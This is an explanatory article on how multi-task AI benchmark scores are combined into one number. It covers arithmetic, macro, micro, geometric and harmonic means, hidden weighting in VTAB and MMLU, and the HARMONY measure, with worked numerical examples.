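# Macro-averages, geometric means and other ways to summarise multi-task benchmark scores

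## How a table of task scores becomes one number

A multi-task benchmark is a set of tests, called tasks, for comparing AI models. Each model gets one score per task, such as the percentage of questions it answered correctly. GLUE, an early benchmark for language understanding, has nine tasks; MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, has 57 subjects. Most readers want one figure per model, so the people who run a benchmark usually take the arithmetic mean of its task scores. They could instead average within groups of tasks first, take a geometric or harmonic mean, rescale the scores, or use medians or ranks. These methods do not always rank the same model first, and much of the disagreement comes from implicit weights in the arithmetic mean.

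A multi-task benchmark produces a table with a row for each model and a column for each task. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark's scoring rule as a function that takes such a table and returns an ordering of the models. The figures below come from a table for the VTAB benchmark in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2019), which compared 18 ways of preparing an image-recognition model across 19 tasks, with 1,000 labelled examples per task to learn from.

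| Method | Pets (breeds of cat and dog) | Camelyon (tumour tissue) | Clevr-Count (number of objects) | dSprites location (position of a shape) | Mean of all 19 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training with labels and rotated images | 88.8 | 80.5 | 48.2 | 92.5 | 67.5 |
| Pre-training with labels | 89.1 | 79.7 | 41.8 | 81.0 | 65.6 |
| Pre-training with rotated images only | 49.0 | 77.8 | 44.4 | 87.0 | 59.5 |
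| No pre-training | 13.3 | 73.5 | 38.5 | 87.9 | 42.1 |

The last column is the task mean. For a model with scores s1, s2, …, sN on N tasks, it is (s1 + s2 + … + sN)/N. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, call averaging the most common way to aggregate scores. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, describe it as an unspoken utilitarianism, in which a point counts the same on every task. The mean is easy to understand, and it depends only on the model's own scores, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing means, though it can change existing ranks.

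Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) gave equal weight to the eight tasks in *SuperGLUE*, the harder successor to GLUE, saying they lacked "a fair criterion" for any other weights. Where a task had two metrics, they averaged those first. Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, report that all the benchmarks built on GLUE's pattern do the same.

Shavrina and Malykh object that equal task weights ignore the size of the test sets. SuperGLUE's smallest task, working out which noun a pronoun refers to, has 146 test items, while its largest, ReCoRD, has about 10,000 fill-in-the-blank questions on news articles. With equal task weights, one pronoun item moves the overall score about as much as 68 ReCoRD items. The micro-average instead pools the questions of all tasks and takes the share answered correctly, but ReCoRD would then make up about 57% of SuperGLUE. These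 weights are arbitrary too, because they depend on how many items somebody happened to collect for each task.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

Each task has a nominal weight of 1/N in the task mean, so a model can make up for a point lost on one task with a point gained on any other. The weight does not measure how much a task affects the final order of the models, although people tend to read it that way.

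Take two models and ten tasks. Model A scores 81 on each of the first nine tasks and model B scores 80. On the tenth, A scores 50 and B scores 70. The means are 77.9 for A and 79.0 for B, so B comes first with the worse result on nine tasks out of ten. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the differences:

(9 × 1 − 20)/10 = −1.1

The nine close tasks together put A ahead by 0.9 points, and the tenth puts B ahead by 2.0. Every task had a nominal weight of 10%, but the spread of the scores decided the order. A would have won if the gap on the tenth task had been under 9 points. The level of the scores doesn't affect the order, since adding ten points to both models on a task leaves the gap between them unchanged.

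The top two rows of the VTAB table show a milder case. Adding rotated images to the pre-training raises the mean over the 19 tasks by 1.9 points, and nearly a third of that gain comes from one task, dSprites location, where the score rises by 11.5 points.

Measuring a task's influence across more than two models requires a statistic. Stanley and Wang proposed one in psychometrics in 1968, the "effective weight", which is the covariance between a task's weighted score and the overall score, divided by the variance of the overall score. Effective weights add up to one, so they show how much of the variation in the overall score comes from each task. A task can have a negative effective weight if models that do well on it tend to do badly overall. In the VTAB table, Pets and Camelyon both have a nominal weight of 5.3%, but across all 18 methods the effective weight is about 12% for Pets, where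 scores run from 7.4 to 89.1, and about 2% for Camelyon, where they run from 65.9 to 82.1.

Giving indicators equal weights does not guarantee them equal influence on the combined score, a problem much older than AI benchmarks. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) discusses it for composite indices such as university league tables. In one example, a dean wants publications, teaching and administration to count equally in staff ratings, so each gets a weight of one third. If the three indicators are uncorrelated and have variances of 7, 1 and 1, publications account for 7/9 of the variance in the ratings and the other two for 1/9 each. (The paper prints 1/63 for those two, which must be a slip because the three shares have to add up to one.)

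Giving every indicator the same variance does not fully fix this, because correlated indicators reinforce each other in the sum, and an indicator that is uncorrelated with the rest tends to have less influence. In a second version of the example, all three variances are equal, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7. The squared correlation with the overall rating is then 0.66 for each of those two and 0.23 for publications, so by this measure publications matter about a third as much as teaching.

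Tasks can contribute even more unequally when the quantity measured has no upper limit. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks* (2026) adds up the energy that language models use on seven test components. If the components contributed equally, each would account for 14% of the variation between configurations. In a plain sum, a coding test, LiveCodeBench, accounts for 27–36%, and an instruction-following test, IFEval, for only 3–7%.

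Sometimes the people who build an index choose a task's spread directly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a current index of nine evaluations in four categories, each category worth 25%. Raschka, who keeps profiles of language models, lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge, for a total of 26.0. One of the nine evaluations, worth 15% of the index, yields an Elo rating, which is computed from head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. A lead of 200 Elo points thus becomes 10 points on the evaluation and 1.5 points in the index. If the divisor were 1,000, the same lead would be worth 3 points in the index (as long as neither rating hit the cut-off), even though the evaluation's nominal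 weight would still be 15%.

### Three hidden weightings in VTAB

Zhai and colleagues named three ways in which their own task mean weights the tasks implicitly.

Three of VTAB's 16 image collections each supply two of its 19 tasks. The Clevr collection, for example, is used both for counting the objects in a picture (Clevr-Count) and for estimating how far away the nearest one is (Clevr-Dist). Clevr therefore gets 2/19 of the weight, or 10.5%, whereas weighting the collections equally would give it 6.3%. Dehghani and colleagues point out that the extra weight is harmful here because Clevr-Dist scores correlate negatively with the overall mean, and counting the collection twice makes the mean noisier.

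**Groups of unequal size.** VTAB has seven tasks on everyday photographs, four on specialised images such as satellite pictures and medical scans, and eight on the structure of a scene. If every task counts equally, the groups' weights are 37%, 21% and 42%, so scene structure counts twice as much as specialised images only because it has twice as many tasks. Such imbalances can affect overall scores. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, examined 19 language-model benchmarks and removed items from over-represented subdomains. Overall scores shifted substantially on benchmarks where performance was uneven across subdomains, and stayed comparatively stable on the others.

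**Unequal score ranges.** This is the Pets and Camelyon problem: the tasks on which methods differ most have the most say in the order.

The first two weightings come from nominal weights, so changing those weights can correct them. This is usually done with a macro-average, which averages within each dataset or group and then across them, so that each counts equally. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a score of this kind, with categories such as safety and instruction-following. However, regrouping doesn't correct for unequal ranges. A task with a wide range of scores still dominates the others in its group, and a group with widely spread averages still dominates the other groups. Correcting for ranges requires changing the scores themselves, either by putting them on a different scale or by keeping only their order. Zhai and colleagues tried a geometric mean and several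 kinds of rank for this purpose, though whether a geometric mean works is open to doubt.

### Ceilings, floors and a measure of agreement

Scores range more widely on some tasks than on others, partly because the scale is bounded. Headroom is the distance between a model's score on a task and the highest possible score. Wang and colleagues use the word for the gap between a model and human performance, but a model can exceed the human score and still have headroom in the sense used here. A model at 97% accuracy can gain at most 3 points, while a model at 40% can gain up to 60. Zhai and colleagues reasoned that the maximum score limits the range of scores on easy tasks, so the mean implicitly favours tasks with more headroom.

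In their own results, 14 of the 18 methods scored 100.0 on dSprites location when trained on the full datasets rather than on 1,000 examples. The task still has a nominal weight of 1/19, but it doesn't affect how those 14 rank against each other. With 1,000 examples, it accounted for nearly a third of the lead that pre-training with labels and rotated images held over pre-training with labels alone.

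The chance level is the score that random guessing would get on a task. It is 50% on Camelyon, which has two possible answers; 2.7% on Pets, which has 37; and 2.1% on a texture task, which has 47. A score of 50 is therefore no better than guessing on Camelyon but respectable on Pets. One of the weaker VTAB methods scored exactly 2.1 on the texture task and had apparently learned nothing about it. A high chance level adds the same points to every model's score, and these cancel when two models are compared. But it harms the comparison by compressing the range of scores. Models that beat guessing must fit between 50 and 100 on Camelyon, but can spread between 2.7 and 100 on Pets.

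To see whether any of this alters a ranking, one needs a measure of how far two rankings agree. Kendall's tau is the common choice. It takes every possible pair of models and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. Without ties,

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order)/(all pairs)

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Four models make six pairs, so swapping two neighbours leaves five pairs in agreement and one in conflict, and tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Among 18 models there are 153 pairs, and the same swap gives 0.99. Zhai and colleagues used tau to compare the task mean with its alternatives and found high agreement. Two rankings with a high tau can still have different winners, because swapping the top two models lowers tau by the same amount as swapping the bottom two.

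### What the number is for

In the ten-task example, B wins because of its score on one task. Whether that makes the result wrong depends on what the overall score is for.

Suppose a company has 1,000 jobs, 100 of each of the ten kinds, and the scores are the percentages of jobs that each model completes. A will complete 779 and B will complete 790, so B is the better purchase. The wide gap on the tenth task should count in full because it represents 20 jobs. For this purpose, each task's weight should be its share of the workload. If the tenth kind makes up only 2% of the jobs, A completes about 80.4% of the total and B 79.8%, so A is the better purchase. The two models tie when the tenth kind makes up 1 in 21 jobs, or just under 5%.

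*Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (Smith, 1988) sets out this view for computer speeds. Each program's weight should be its share of the real job mix, and the single number should be directly proportional to performance on that mix. The buyer can count the jobs, which provides the "fair criterion" that Wang and colleagues lacked. The type of average depends on what the scores measure. Success rates call for a weighted arithmetic mean because completed jobs add up, but speeds need a different type of average.

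Most AI benchmarks are not based on such a job mix. Their overall scores are used to rank models, either publicly or inside a company. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, describes its score as a summary for comparing variants of the model and a target to improve against. Because a ranking doesn't need a meaningful unit, benchmark designers can choose from more kinds of average, including ones that change the scale or discard it. But they have to decide how much a large win on one task should count against small losses on several others, and they have no workload to base that decision on.

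A middle position treats the tasks as a sample from a larger population. In *War of the Benchmark Means*, Mashey (2004) distinguishes analysis of a known workload from estimates based on a sample of programs, and asks people who make such estimates to acknowledge the uncertainty and preferably quantify it. VTAB's mean score over 19 hand-picked tasks is an estimate of this kind. Its stated target is a method's expected score over all the tasks that a person can solve from visual input alone. As Zhai and colleagues acknowledge, this assumes that the 19 tasks represent the whole population without bias. If eight of them concern scene structure only because simulators make such tasks easy to generate, weighting all tasks equally gives a biased estimate of the expected score.

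## Macro-averaging over groups of tasks

The macro-average gives every group of tasks the same weight, just as the micro-average does for questions and the task mean for tasks. Suppose a model answers c1 of the q1 questions in the first task correctly, c2 of the q2 in the second, and so on up to task N. Then

micro-average = (c1 + c2 + … + cN)/(q1 + q2 + … + qN)

macro-average = (a1 + a2 + … + aG)/G

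where G is the number of groups and ag is the model's mean score over the tasks in group g. Each group has a weight of 1/G. If group g contains ng tasks, they split that weight equally, so each of them gets 1/(G × ng). The smaller the group, the more each of its tasks counts.

Authors use "macro" for more than one of these steps. *Building Telecom Language Models with RSOD* (2026) averages a model's question scores within each "route" (its name for a group of questions) and then averages across routes, with no task-level step in between. For MMLU, a macro-average usually means the mean of the 57 subject scores, which is the task mean in the terms used here. Professional law supplies 1,534 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions, so it makes up 10.9% of the micro-average but only 1.8% of the mean over subjects. If two models differ by 10 points in law and tie on everything else, their micro-averages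 differ by 1.1 points and their macro-averages by 0.2.

All three averages can give different results. For example, a benchmark might have six mathematics tasks of 100 questions each, three law tasks of 200 questions each and one medicine task of 2,000 questions. Model P scores 80 on every mathematics task, 60 on every law task and 40 on medicine. Model Q scores 68 on every task.

| Average | Weight of mathematics | Weight of law | Weight of medicine | P | Q |
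|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-average | 18.75% | 18.75% | 62.5% | 51.3 | 68 |
| Task mean | 60% | 30% | 10% | 70 | 68 |
| Macro-average | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 60 | 68 |

P leads on the task mean because most of the tasks are in its best subject. With equal group weights, Q leads by 8 points. Each mathematics task then counts for 1/18 of the total and the medicine task for 1/3, six times as much. If the benchmark is meant to measure competence across three fields, the task mean overstates P's competence because mathematics happens to have six tasks. But if the benchmark represents a workload that is 60% mathematics, P is the better model.

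### The cost in noise

Equal group weights put a lot of trust in small groups. Test scores contain random error: a different set of questions, or a second run of the same model, would have given slightly different numbers. Suppose the errors on the ten tasks are independent and all have the same variance, v. The variance of a weighted average is then v times the sum of the squared weights. For the task mean that sum is 10 × (1/10)², or 1/10. For the macro-average it is

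6 × (1/18)² + 3 × (1/9)² + 1 × (1/3)² = 1/6

The macro-average is therefore as noisy as a plain mean of six tasks, although the benchmark has ten. If each task score has a standard error of 3 points, the standard error of the overall score is 0.95 points under the task mean and 1.22 points under the macro-average. The medicine task alone contributes two thirds of the macro-average's variance.

In general, the macro-average has the precision of

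G²/(1/n1 + 1/n2 + … + 1/nG)

equally weighted tasks. This equals the actual number of tasks when all groups have the same size, and it falls furthest when a group has only one or two. VTAB, with groups of seven, four and eight, loses little: its 19 tasks do the work of about 17.4.

The assumption of equal errors matters because a score's standard error depends on the number of questions. A model that gets 68% of questions right has a standard error of about 4.7 points on a test of 100 questions and about 1 point on a test of 2,000. If the lone medicine task has 2,000 questions, as in the table, giving it a third of the weight is much less risky than it would be under equal errors. But a large test set reduces only the error in the score on that one task. The task may still not represent medicine, and the models might have ranked differently on a second medicine task.

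Deleting tasks from the larger groups also evens out the groups, but it wastes data. Cutting the ten-task benchmark to one task per field leaves three tasks, whereas reweighting all ten gives the same precision as six tasks.

### Regrouping VTAB

In VTAB, equal group weights give a specialised task 8.3% of the total, up from 5.3% under the task mean. A natural-image task drops to 4.8% and a scene-structure task to 4.2%. Zhai and colleagues found that this barely changes the overall ranking of their 18 methods, but two methods in the middle of the table come very close to swapping places.

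One is Rotation, which appeared earlier as pre-training with rotated images only. The other is BigBiGAN, which takes its representation of images from a component of an image-generating model. With 1,000 labelled examples per task, Rotation has a task mean 0.46 points above BigBiGAN's. It owes the lead to one group. BigBiGAN is 3.31 points better on natural images and 0.50 better on specialised ones, while Rotation is 4.24 points better on scene structure. With equal group weights, Rotation's lead becomes

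(−3.31 − 0.50 + 4.24)/3 = 0.14

Rotation stays narrowly ahead of BigBiGAN. With the specialised group's weight held at one third, BigBiGAN would overtake Rotation if the weight of scene structure fell from 33.3% to about 31.4%.

First place depends much less on the group weights. Pre-training with labels and rotated images has the best average in the natural and specialised groups, and on scene structure only Rotation beats it, by 0.7 points. Rotation could take first place only if scene structure made up more than 87% of the total weight. But when Dehghani and colleagues evaluated a larger set of 32 models on VTAB, they found that a different model came first in each of the three categories, so the group weights do affect which of those models comes first overall.

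With more labelled data, the ranking can stop depending on the weights. When Zhai and colleagues trained on the full datasets, Rotation beat BigBiGAN in all three groups, by 0.2, 1.4 and 6.5 points, so no set of weights on those groups can reverse the order of the two methods. Checking whether one method wins in every group takes a few seconds and is a better first step than arguing about the weights.

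### Who draws the boundaries

Macro-averaging stops the number of tasks in each group from determining the group's weight, but it makes the score depend on how the tasks are divided into groups, which is also arbitrary. VTAB's division is reasonable, but so are others. The specialised group could be split into its two named halves, satellite or aerial images and medical images. The natural and specialised groups might also be merged, since both consist of real pictures sorted by content. The table below gives Rotation's lead over BigBiGAN under several groupings, calculated from the same published scores. A minus sign means BigBiGAN leads.

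| What gets equal weight | Rotation's lead |
|---|---|
| 19 tasks | 0.46 |
| Three groups, as published | 0.14 |
| Four groups, with satellite and medical images separate | −0.02 |
| 16 image collections | −0.10 |
| Two groups, with natural and specialised images merged | 0.97 |
| Two groups, with specialised images and scene structure merged | −0.33 |

A lead of 0.02 is a tie, since rounding in the published scores could have produced it. The results still range from almost a full point in favour of Rotation to a third of a point against it, even though the task scores are the same throughout.

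Moving a single task whose grouping is debatable can matter as much as adding a whole new group. KITTI consists of photographs taken from a car, and the task is to estimate the distance to the nearest vehicle. VTAB groups it with the scene-structure tasks because of the question, though its pictures come from an ordinary camera, like those in the natural group. Moving KITTI to the natural group raises Rotation's lead over BigBiGAN from 0.14 to 0.45, almost the same as its lead under the task mean. The lead grows because Rotation is 5.8 points better on KITTI, which then offsets some of BigBiGAN's advantage on natural images.

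When a designer splits one of G groups in two, the combined weight of its tasks rises from 1/G to 2/(G + 1), and the weight of every other group falls from 1/G to 1/(G + 1). In the benchmark with three fields, splitting mathematics into algebra and geometry raises its weight from a third to half, and P's macro-average rises from 60 to 65. With three mathematics groups, P scores 68 and ties with Q, and with four it scores 70 and wins. Merging groups reduces their combined weight. If law and medicine become a single group called "professions", P scores 67.5, half a point below Q. A developer who knows the task scores before drawing up the groups therefore has a good deal of freedom to choose the winner, so it is safer to fix the groups before anyone runs a model.

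### Weights from correlations or from use

One could try to avoid drawing group boundaries by using the scores to estimate which tasks overlap. If models that do well on one task nearly always do well on another, the two tasks provide much the same information and should perhaps split the weight of one task. A simple method is to add up the absolute correlations between a task and every task, including itself, and make the task's weight proportional to the reciprocal of the sum.

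Suppose the six mathematics tasks correlate perfectly with one another and not at all with anything else. Each task's correlations, including its correlation with itself, sum to 6, giving it a raw weight of 1/6. Together the six count as one task, as they would in a macro-average with mathematics as a single group. If they correlate at 0.5 instead, each sum is 3.5 and together they count as about 1.7 tasks. With the same correlation among the law tasks, mathematics gets 41% of the total weight, between its 33% in the macro-average and its 60% in the task mean. The weights change gradually with the overlap, and nobody has to decide whether statistics belongs to mathematics.

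One drawback of this weighting is that the correlations depend on which models are in the table, so adding a model can change every model's score. Worse, a task whose results are mostly noise would get a large weight because it doesn't correlate with the other tasks. Clevr-Dist, the depth-estimation task in VTAB whose scores correlate negatively with the overall mean, is a likely example. Zhai and colleagues tried a more elaborate scheme by Balduzzi and colleagues, which also derives its weights from the scores and aims to prevent duplicated tasks from distorting the results. It changed the ranking more than weighting groups or image collections equally did.

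Weights can also reflect how often each capability appears in real-world tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indices that do this for single fields, such as law, healthcare or finance. The company bases the weights on a classification of work activities in the style of O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The finance and accounting index gives 25% of its weight to business knowledge and 30% to AA-Briefcase, an evaluation of multi-step office work such as building a spreadsheet. AA-Briefcase has only 15% of the weight in the company's general index.

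The two approaches serve different purposes and can conflict. An accountant who spends most of the day on spreadsheets has no reason to discount five spreadsheet tasks because they correlate, since each represents work that somebody has to do. Correlation matters when the score is supposed to measure breadth, because five similar tasks give little more evidence of breadth than one. Weights based on use still require a judgement about what to count, since an activity that makes up 5% of an accountant's tasks may account for far more of the hours or the expensive mistakes.

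### HARMONY and the groups inside a benchmark

A benchmark that reports a single accuracy may also contain unlabelled groups of very different sizes. Uzunoğlu and colleagues, whose pruning experiment was described earlier, devised a measure called HARMONY to detect when such groups make the overall accuracy unrepresentative. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a high value means that accuracy is close to the average on much of the benchmark, across many groups.

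The procedure first sorts the questions into groups, which the paper calls subdomains. It treats two questions as similar if the model assigns similar probabilities to the possible next words after each, and a clustering algorithm uses these similarities to form between 2 and 20 subdomains. Because the probabilities depend on the model, the groups can differ from model to model.

Let wi be subdomain i's share of the questions, xi the model's accuracy on it, and m the overall accuracy. Each subdomain gets a closeness score

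Ki = exp(−((xi − m)/b)²)

which is 1 if its accuracy equals the average and shrinks towards 0 as the two move apart. The constant b sets how fast it shrinks, and it grows with the typical spread of the model's own subdomain accuracies. Multiplying each share wi by Ki, and dividing by the total so that the results add up to 1, gives a set of proportions p1, …, pk. HARMONY is their entropy, a standard measure of evenness, divided by its maximum:

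HARMONY = −(p1 ln p1 + … + pk ln pk)/ln k

It equals 1 when all the proportions are equal and approaches 0 when one subdomain has nearly everything.

HARMONY depends on the relative sizes of the subdomains as well as on how a model's accuracy varies between them. If the three fields are the subdomains and, for simplicity, all ten tasks have the same number of questions, the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. Model P, with accuracies of 80%, 60% and 40%, then gets a HARMONY of 0.72. Model Q is equally accurate in every field, so its overall score describes each one perfectly, but it gets only 0.82 because the fields differ in size. If the fields were equally large, Q would get 1 and P would get 0.98, even though P's accuracy on mathematics would still be twice its accuracy on medicine. This happens because the constant b increases with P's spread, so P's large gaps barely lower its score. A high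 HARMONY therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is about equally good at everything. The paper partly acknowledges this by presenting HARMONY as a measure of how performance is distributed, not of how large the differences are.

In the pruning experiment, Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested 36 models from five families. They removed between 5% and 50% of a benchmark's questions, choosing ones that were too similar to others, and removed the most where HARMONY was lowest. Accuracy stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which asks about medical research, often by more than chance would explain.

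Heavier cuts could by themselves have caused larger shifts, so the team repeated the experiment with the same percentage cut from every benchmark, ranging from 10% to 50%. The pattern held, and cutting more than about 30% had little additional effect. This is fairly convincing evidence that uneven composition affects scores, but weaker evidence that it affects rankings. The test compared each model's accuracy before and after pruning, and a four-point drop for every model would leave their order unchanged.

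The groups are also uncertain. On a synthetic benchmark with four known domains, the clustering only partly recovered the domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.60 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance). Replacing the model-specific groups with fixed ones based on the wording of the questions gave HARMONY values that correlated at 0.90 with the originals but differed from them by 0.11 on average. Uzunoğlu and colleagues treat pruning as a diagnostic and don't recommend it for building benchmarks.

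Small groups also reintroduce noise. In MMLU's college physics test, Qwen3-14B beats Qwen3-4B by 69.6% to 58.8% overall, but the smaller model leads by 71.4% to 57.1% on special relativity and by 83.3% to 66.7% on electromagnetism. The paper presents these leads as strengths that the overall score hides. But the percentages are multiples of one seventh and one sixth, so the groups may contain as few as seven and six questions. If they do, the smaller model leads by only one answer in each group.

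### How current leaderboards group their tasks

Some leaderboards group their tasks but don't use the groups to compute the overall score. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes one for models trained on limited data. Seven of its nine components are language tasks, and two compare the model's behaviour with that of people. The overall score is the task mean, (7L + 2H)/9, where L is the mean of the seven and H the mean of the two, so language tasks carry 78% of the weight. Among the ten models in the paper's comparison, the one with the best language score, 53.59, doesn't come first because it scores too low on the two human-comparison components. Equal group weights would put it even further behind the leader, since those two components would then make up half the total.

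Others group tasks so that variants of one test don't count several times. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) ran the science exam ARC-Challenge in three versions: with direct answers, with written reasoning, and with reasoning in Italian. They averaged within each benchmark before averaging across benchmarks, so ARC-Challenge had the same weight as a benchmark with one version. By this average, EngGPT2 scored higher than the four other Italian models in the comparison and lower than GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-8B.

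The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives its four categories equal weight, but it doesn't always weight the evaluations within a category equally. AA-Briefcase, for example, accounts for 15% of the index, which is more than half of its category's 25%. Raschka lists the category scores next to the total, so readers can apply their own category weights. If coding counted for half and the other three categories shared the rest equally, Mistral Large 4 would score 23.7 instead of the official 26.0.

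Macro-averaging can also be used within a single task's score. *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents sort scattered records into nested folders. It has three families of 50 tasks each, so the macro-average over families equals the task mean. Each task is scored on sets of three records, by whether the agent has kept the right two closest together. The tasks about design proposals each have 36 excerpts, from 12 proposals that belong to four owners. Among the sets for which the correct hierarchy determines the closest pair, 3,888 test whether the agent has separated the owners and only 216 test whether it has separated one owner's proposals. Pooling these sets would give 95% of the weight to separating owners. *InfoOrgBench* therefore calculates precision (the share of the agent's groupings that are right) and recall (the share of the right groupings that the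 agent finds) at each level, and averages over the two levels.

The choice makes a visible difference on another family of tasks, which use discussion threads. With the same supporting software, Claude Haiku 5.5 leads Grok 4.7 by 5.1 points when all sets are pooled, but by 0.6 on the benchmark's main score, which balances the levels. The main score also deducts points for superfluous folders, and Grok loses more points this way, so balancing the levels must have narrowed the gap by more than 4.5 points.

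Ou and colleagues combine their averaged precision and averaged recall into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two. "Macro F1" can mean either this score or the average of each class's F1 score, and the two formulas can give different results. If one class has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and another has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, the first formula gives 0.75 and the second gives 0.67.

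Sometimes the level of averaging barely affects the ranking. *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial knowledge with more than 43,000 questions, ranks its models both by micro-average and by a macro-average that gives each type of task equal weight. The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.998, where 1 means identical. With 18 models and no ties, swapping only two adjacent models gives this value.

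## Geometric and harmonic means of speeds, errors and other ratios

Some tasks produce scores with no common scale. One program takes a second to run and another takes an hour, and an error in forecasting electricity demand has different units from an error in forecasting shop sales. Regrouping the tasks doesn't help. The usual remedy is to divide each result by a reference system's result on the same task, which gives a ratio for each task. Computer engineers have argued since the 1980s about how to average such ratios, and the same question arises for AI benchmarks that measure speeds or errors.

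Fleming and Wallace set out the problem in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986). They compared the run times of five programs on several processors, including two they called R and M.

| Program | M's time divided by R's | R's time divided by M's |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.59 | 1.71 |
| F | 0.84 | 1.19 |
| H | 2.32 | 0.43 |
| I | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| K | 0.48 | 2.10 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.01 | 1.32 |
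| Geometric mean | 0.86 | 1.17 |

M is 1% slower than R by the arithmetic mean of the first column, but R is 32% slower than M by the arithmetic mean of the second. Both columns use the same run times and differ only in the reference machine. M takes 2.32 times as long as R on program H, which is 1.32 above parity, but the reciprocal, 0.43, is only 0.57 below it. A slower result therefore raises the arithmetic mean by more than a result faster by the same factor lowers it, which favours the reference machine. As a result, two machines can each look slower than the other, but they can never each look faster.

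The geometric mean is the N-th root of the product of N ratios. Inverting every ratio inverts the geometric mean, so both columns give the same comparison, with M taking 0.86 times as long as R and R taking 1.17 times as long as M. Taking a geometric mean amounts to averaging logarithms, and on a logarithmic scale 2.32 and 0.43 are equally far from 1.

Fleming and Wallace also proved that no other average meets three requirements. Let f be a rule that turns N positive ratios into one number. It should be reflexive: if every ratio equals x, the result is x. It should be symmetric, so the order of the programs doesn't matter. And it should be multiplicative:

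f(x1y1, x2y2, …, xNyN) = f(x1, x2, …, xN) × f(y1, y2, …, yN)

The multiplicative property lets us chain comparisons. If M takes 0.9 times as long as R overall, and R takes twice as long as a third machine, then M takes 1.8 times as long as the third machine.

The proof is short. With three ratios a, b and c,

f(a, b, c) × f(b, c, a) × f(c, a, b) = f(abc, abc, abc) = abc

The first step uses the multiplicative property and the second uses the reflexive one. By symmetry, the three factors on the left are equal, so the cube of f(a, b, c) is abc, and f must be the cube root of the product. With N ratios, the same argument uses N rotations of the list. (Without the symmetry requirement, weighted geometric means qualify as well.)

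Comparing total run times also gives consistent results. M's total divided by R's is the same whichever machine serves as the reference, and these comparisons chain together too. The theorem is still correct, because it covers only averages computed from the ratios, and total times depend on more than those. It shows that the geometric mean is the only consistent average for somebody who no longer has the original times, or has a reason to ignore them.

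### Smith's case for total time

Smith saw no reason to ignore them. In his view, the ultimate measure of a computer's performance is the time it needs for a given amount of work, and the geometric mean does not track that time. He called it consistent but "consistently wrong". His example has three computers and two programs. Each program performs 100 million arithmetic operations, and speeds are in millions of operations per second (mflops).

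| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1, seconds | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Program 2, seconds | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total time, seconds | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Arithmetic mean speed, mflops | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed, mflops | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean speed, mflops | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Computer 3 finishes both programs in 40 seconds and Computer 1 takes 1,001, yet Computer 1's arithmetic mean speed is ten times Computer 3's. The geometric mean correctly ranks Computer 3 first but ties the other two, although Computer 2 takes about a ninth as long as Computer 1. Only the harmonic mean is inversely proportional to total time.

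The tie between Computers 1 and 2 does match one workload. According to *In More Depth*, a supplement to a textbook by Patterson and Hennessy, 100 runs of Program 1 and one of Program 2 would take 1,100 seconds on either computer. But by the geometric mean, Computer 3 is also 1.58 times as fast as each of the others. For total running times to give that ratio, Program 1 would have to run about 3 times as often as Program 2 in the comparison with Computer 2, and about 32 times as often in the comparison with Computer 1. No single workload fits all three comparisons, and there usually isn't one that does when three or more computers are compared.

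Smith then reworked an example from Fleming and Wallace's paper. Program 1 has a weight of 0.6 and Program 2 a weight of 0.4. Processor X takes 20 and 40 units of time on them, Y takes 10 and 80, and Z takes 40 and 20. The weighted arithmetic means are 28 for X, 38 for Y and 32 for Z, so Y is the slowest. The weighted geometric mean raises each time to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. It gives 26.4 for X, 23.0 for Y and 30.3 for Z, so Y is the fastest by this measure.

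This is less damaging than it looks, because Fleming and Wallace had themselves used the arithmetic mean for this table. Their rule is to prefer raw times to normalised ones when the total time is meaningful. The two papers agree on what to do with a known workload but disagree on whether the geometric mean is useful without one.

### What the harmonic mean assumes

The harmonic mean of n speeds is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Suppose every program does the same amount of work, F operations, and program i takes Ti seconds, so that its speed is Mi = F/Ti. Then

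n/(1/M1 + … + 1/Mn) = n/(T1/F + … + Tn/F) = nF/(T1 + … + Tn)

The right-hand side is the total number of operations divided by the total time, which is also how the speed of a single program is calculated. If the programs do unequal amounts of work, each needs a weight equal to its share of the operations.

We can also assume equal time instead of equal work. John's *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance* describes a computer that spends half of each day simulating digital circuits and the other half on chemistry. Its overall speed is the arithmetic mean of its two speeds, because each applies for the same length of time. John's general rule for a ratio A/B is to use the harmonic mean if A is the same for every program and the arithmetic mean if B is the same.

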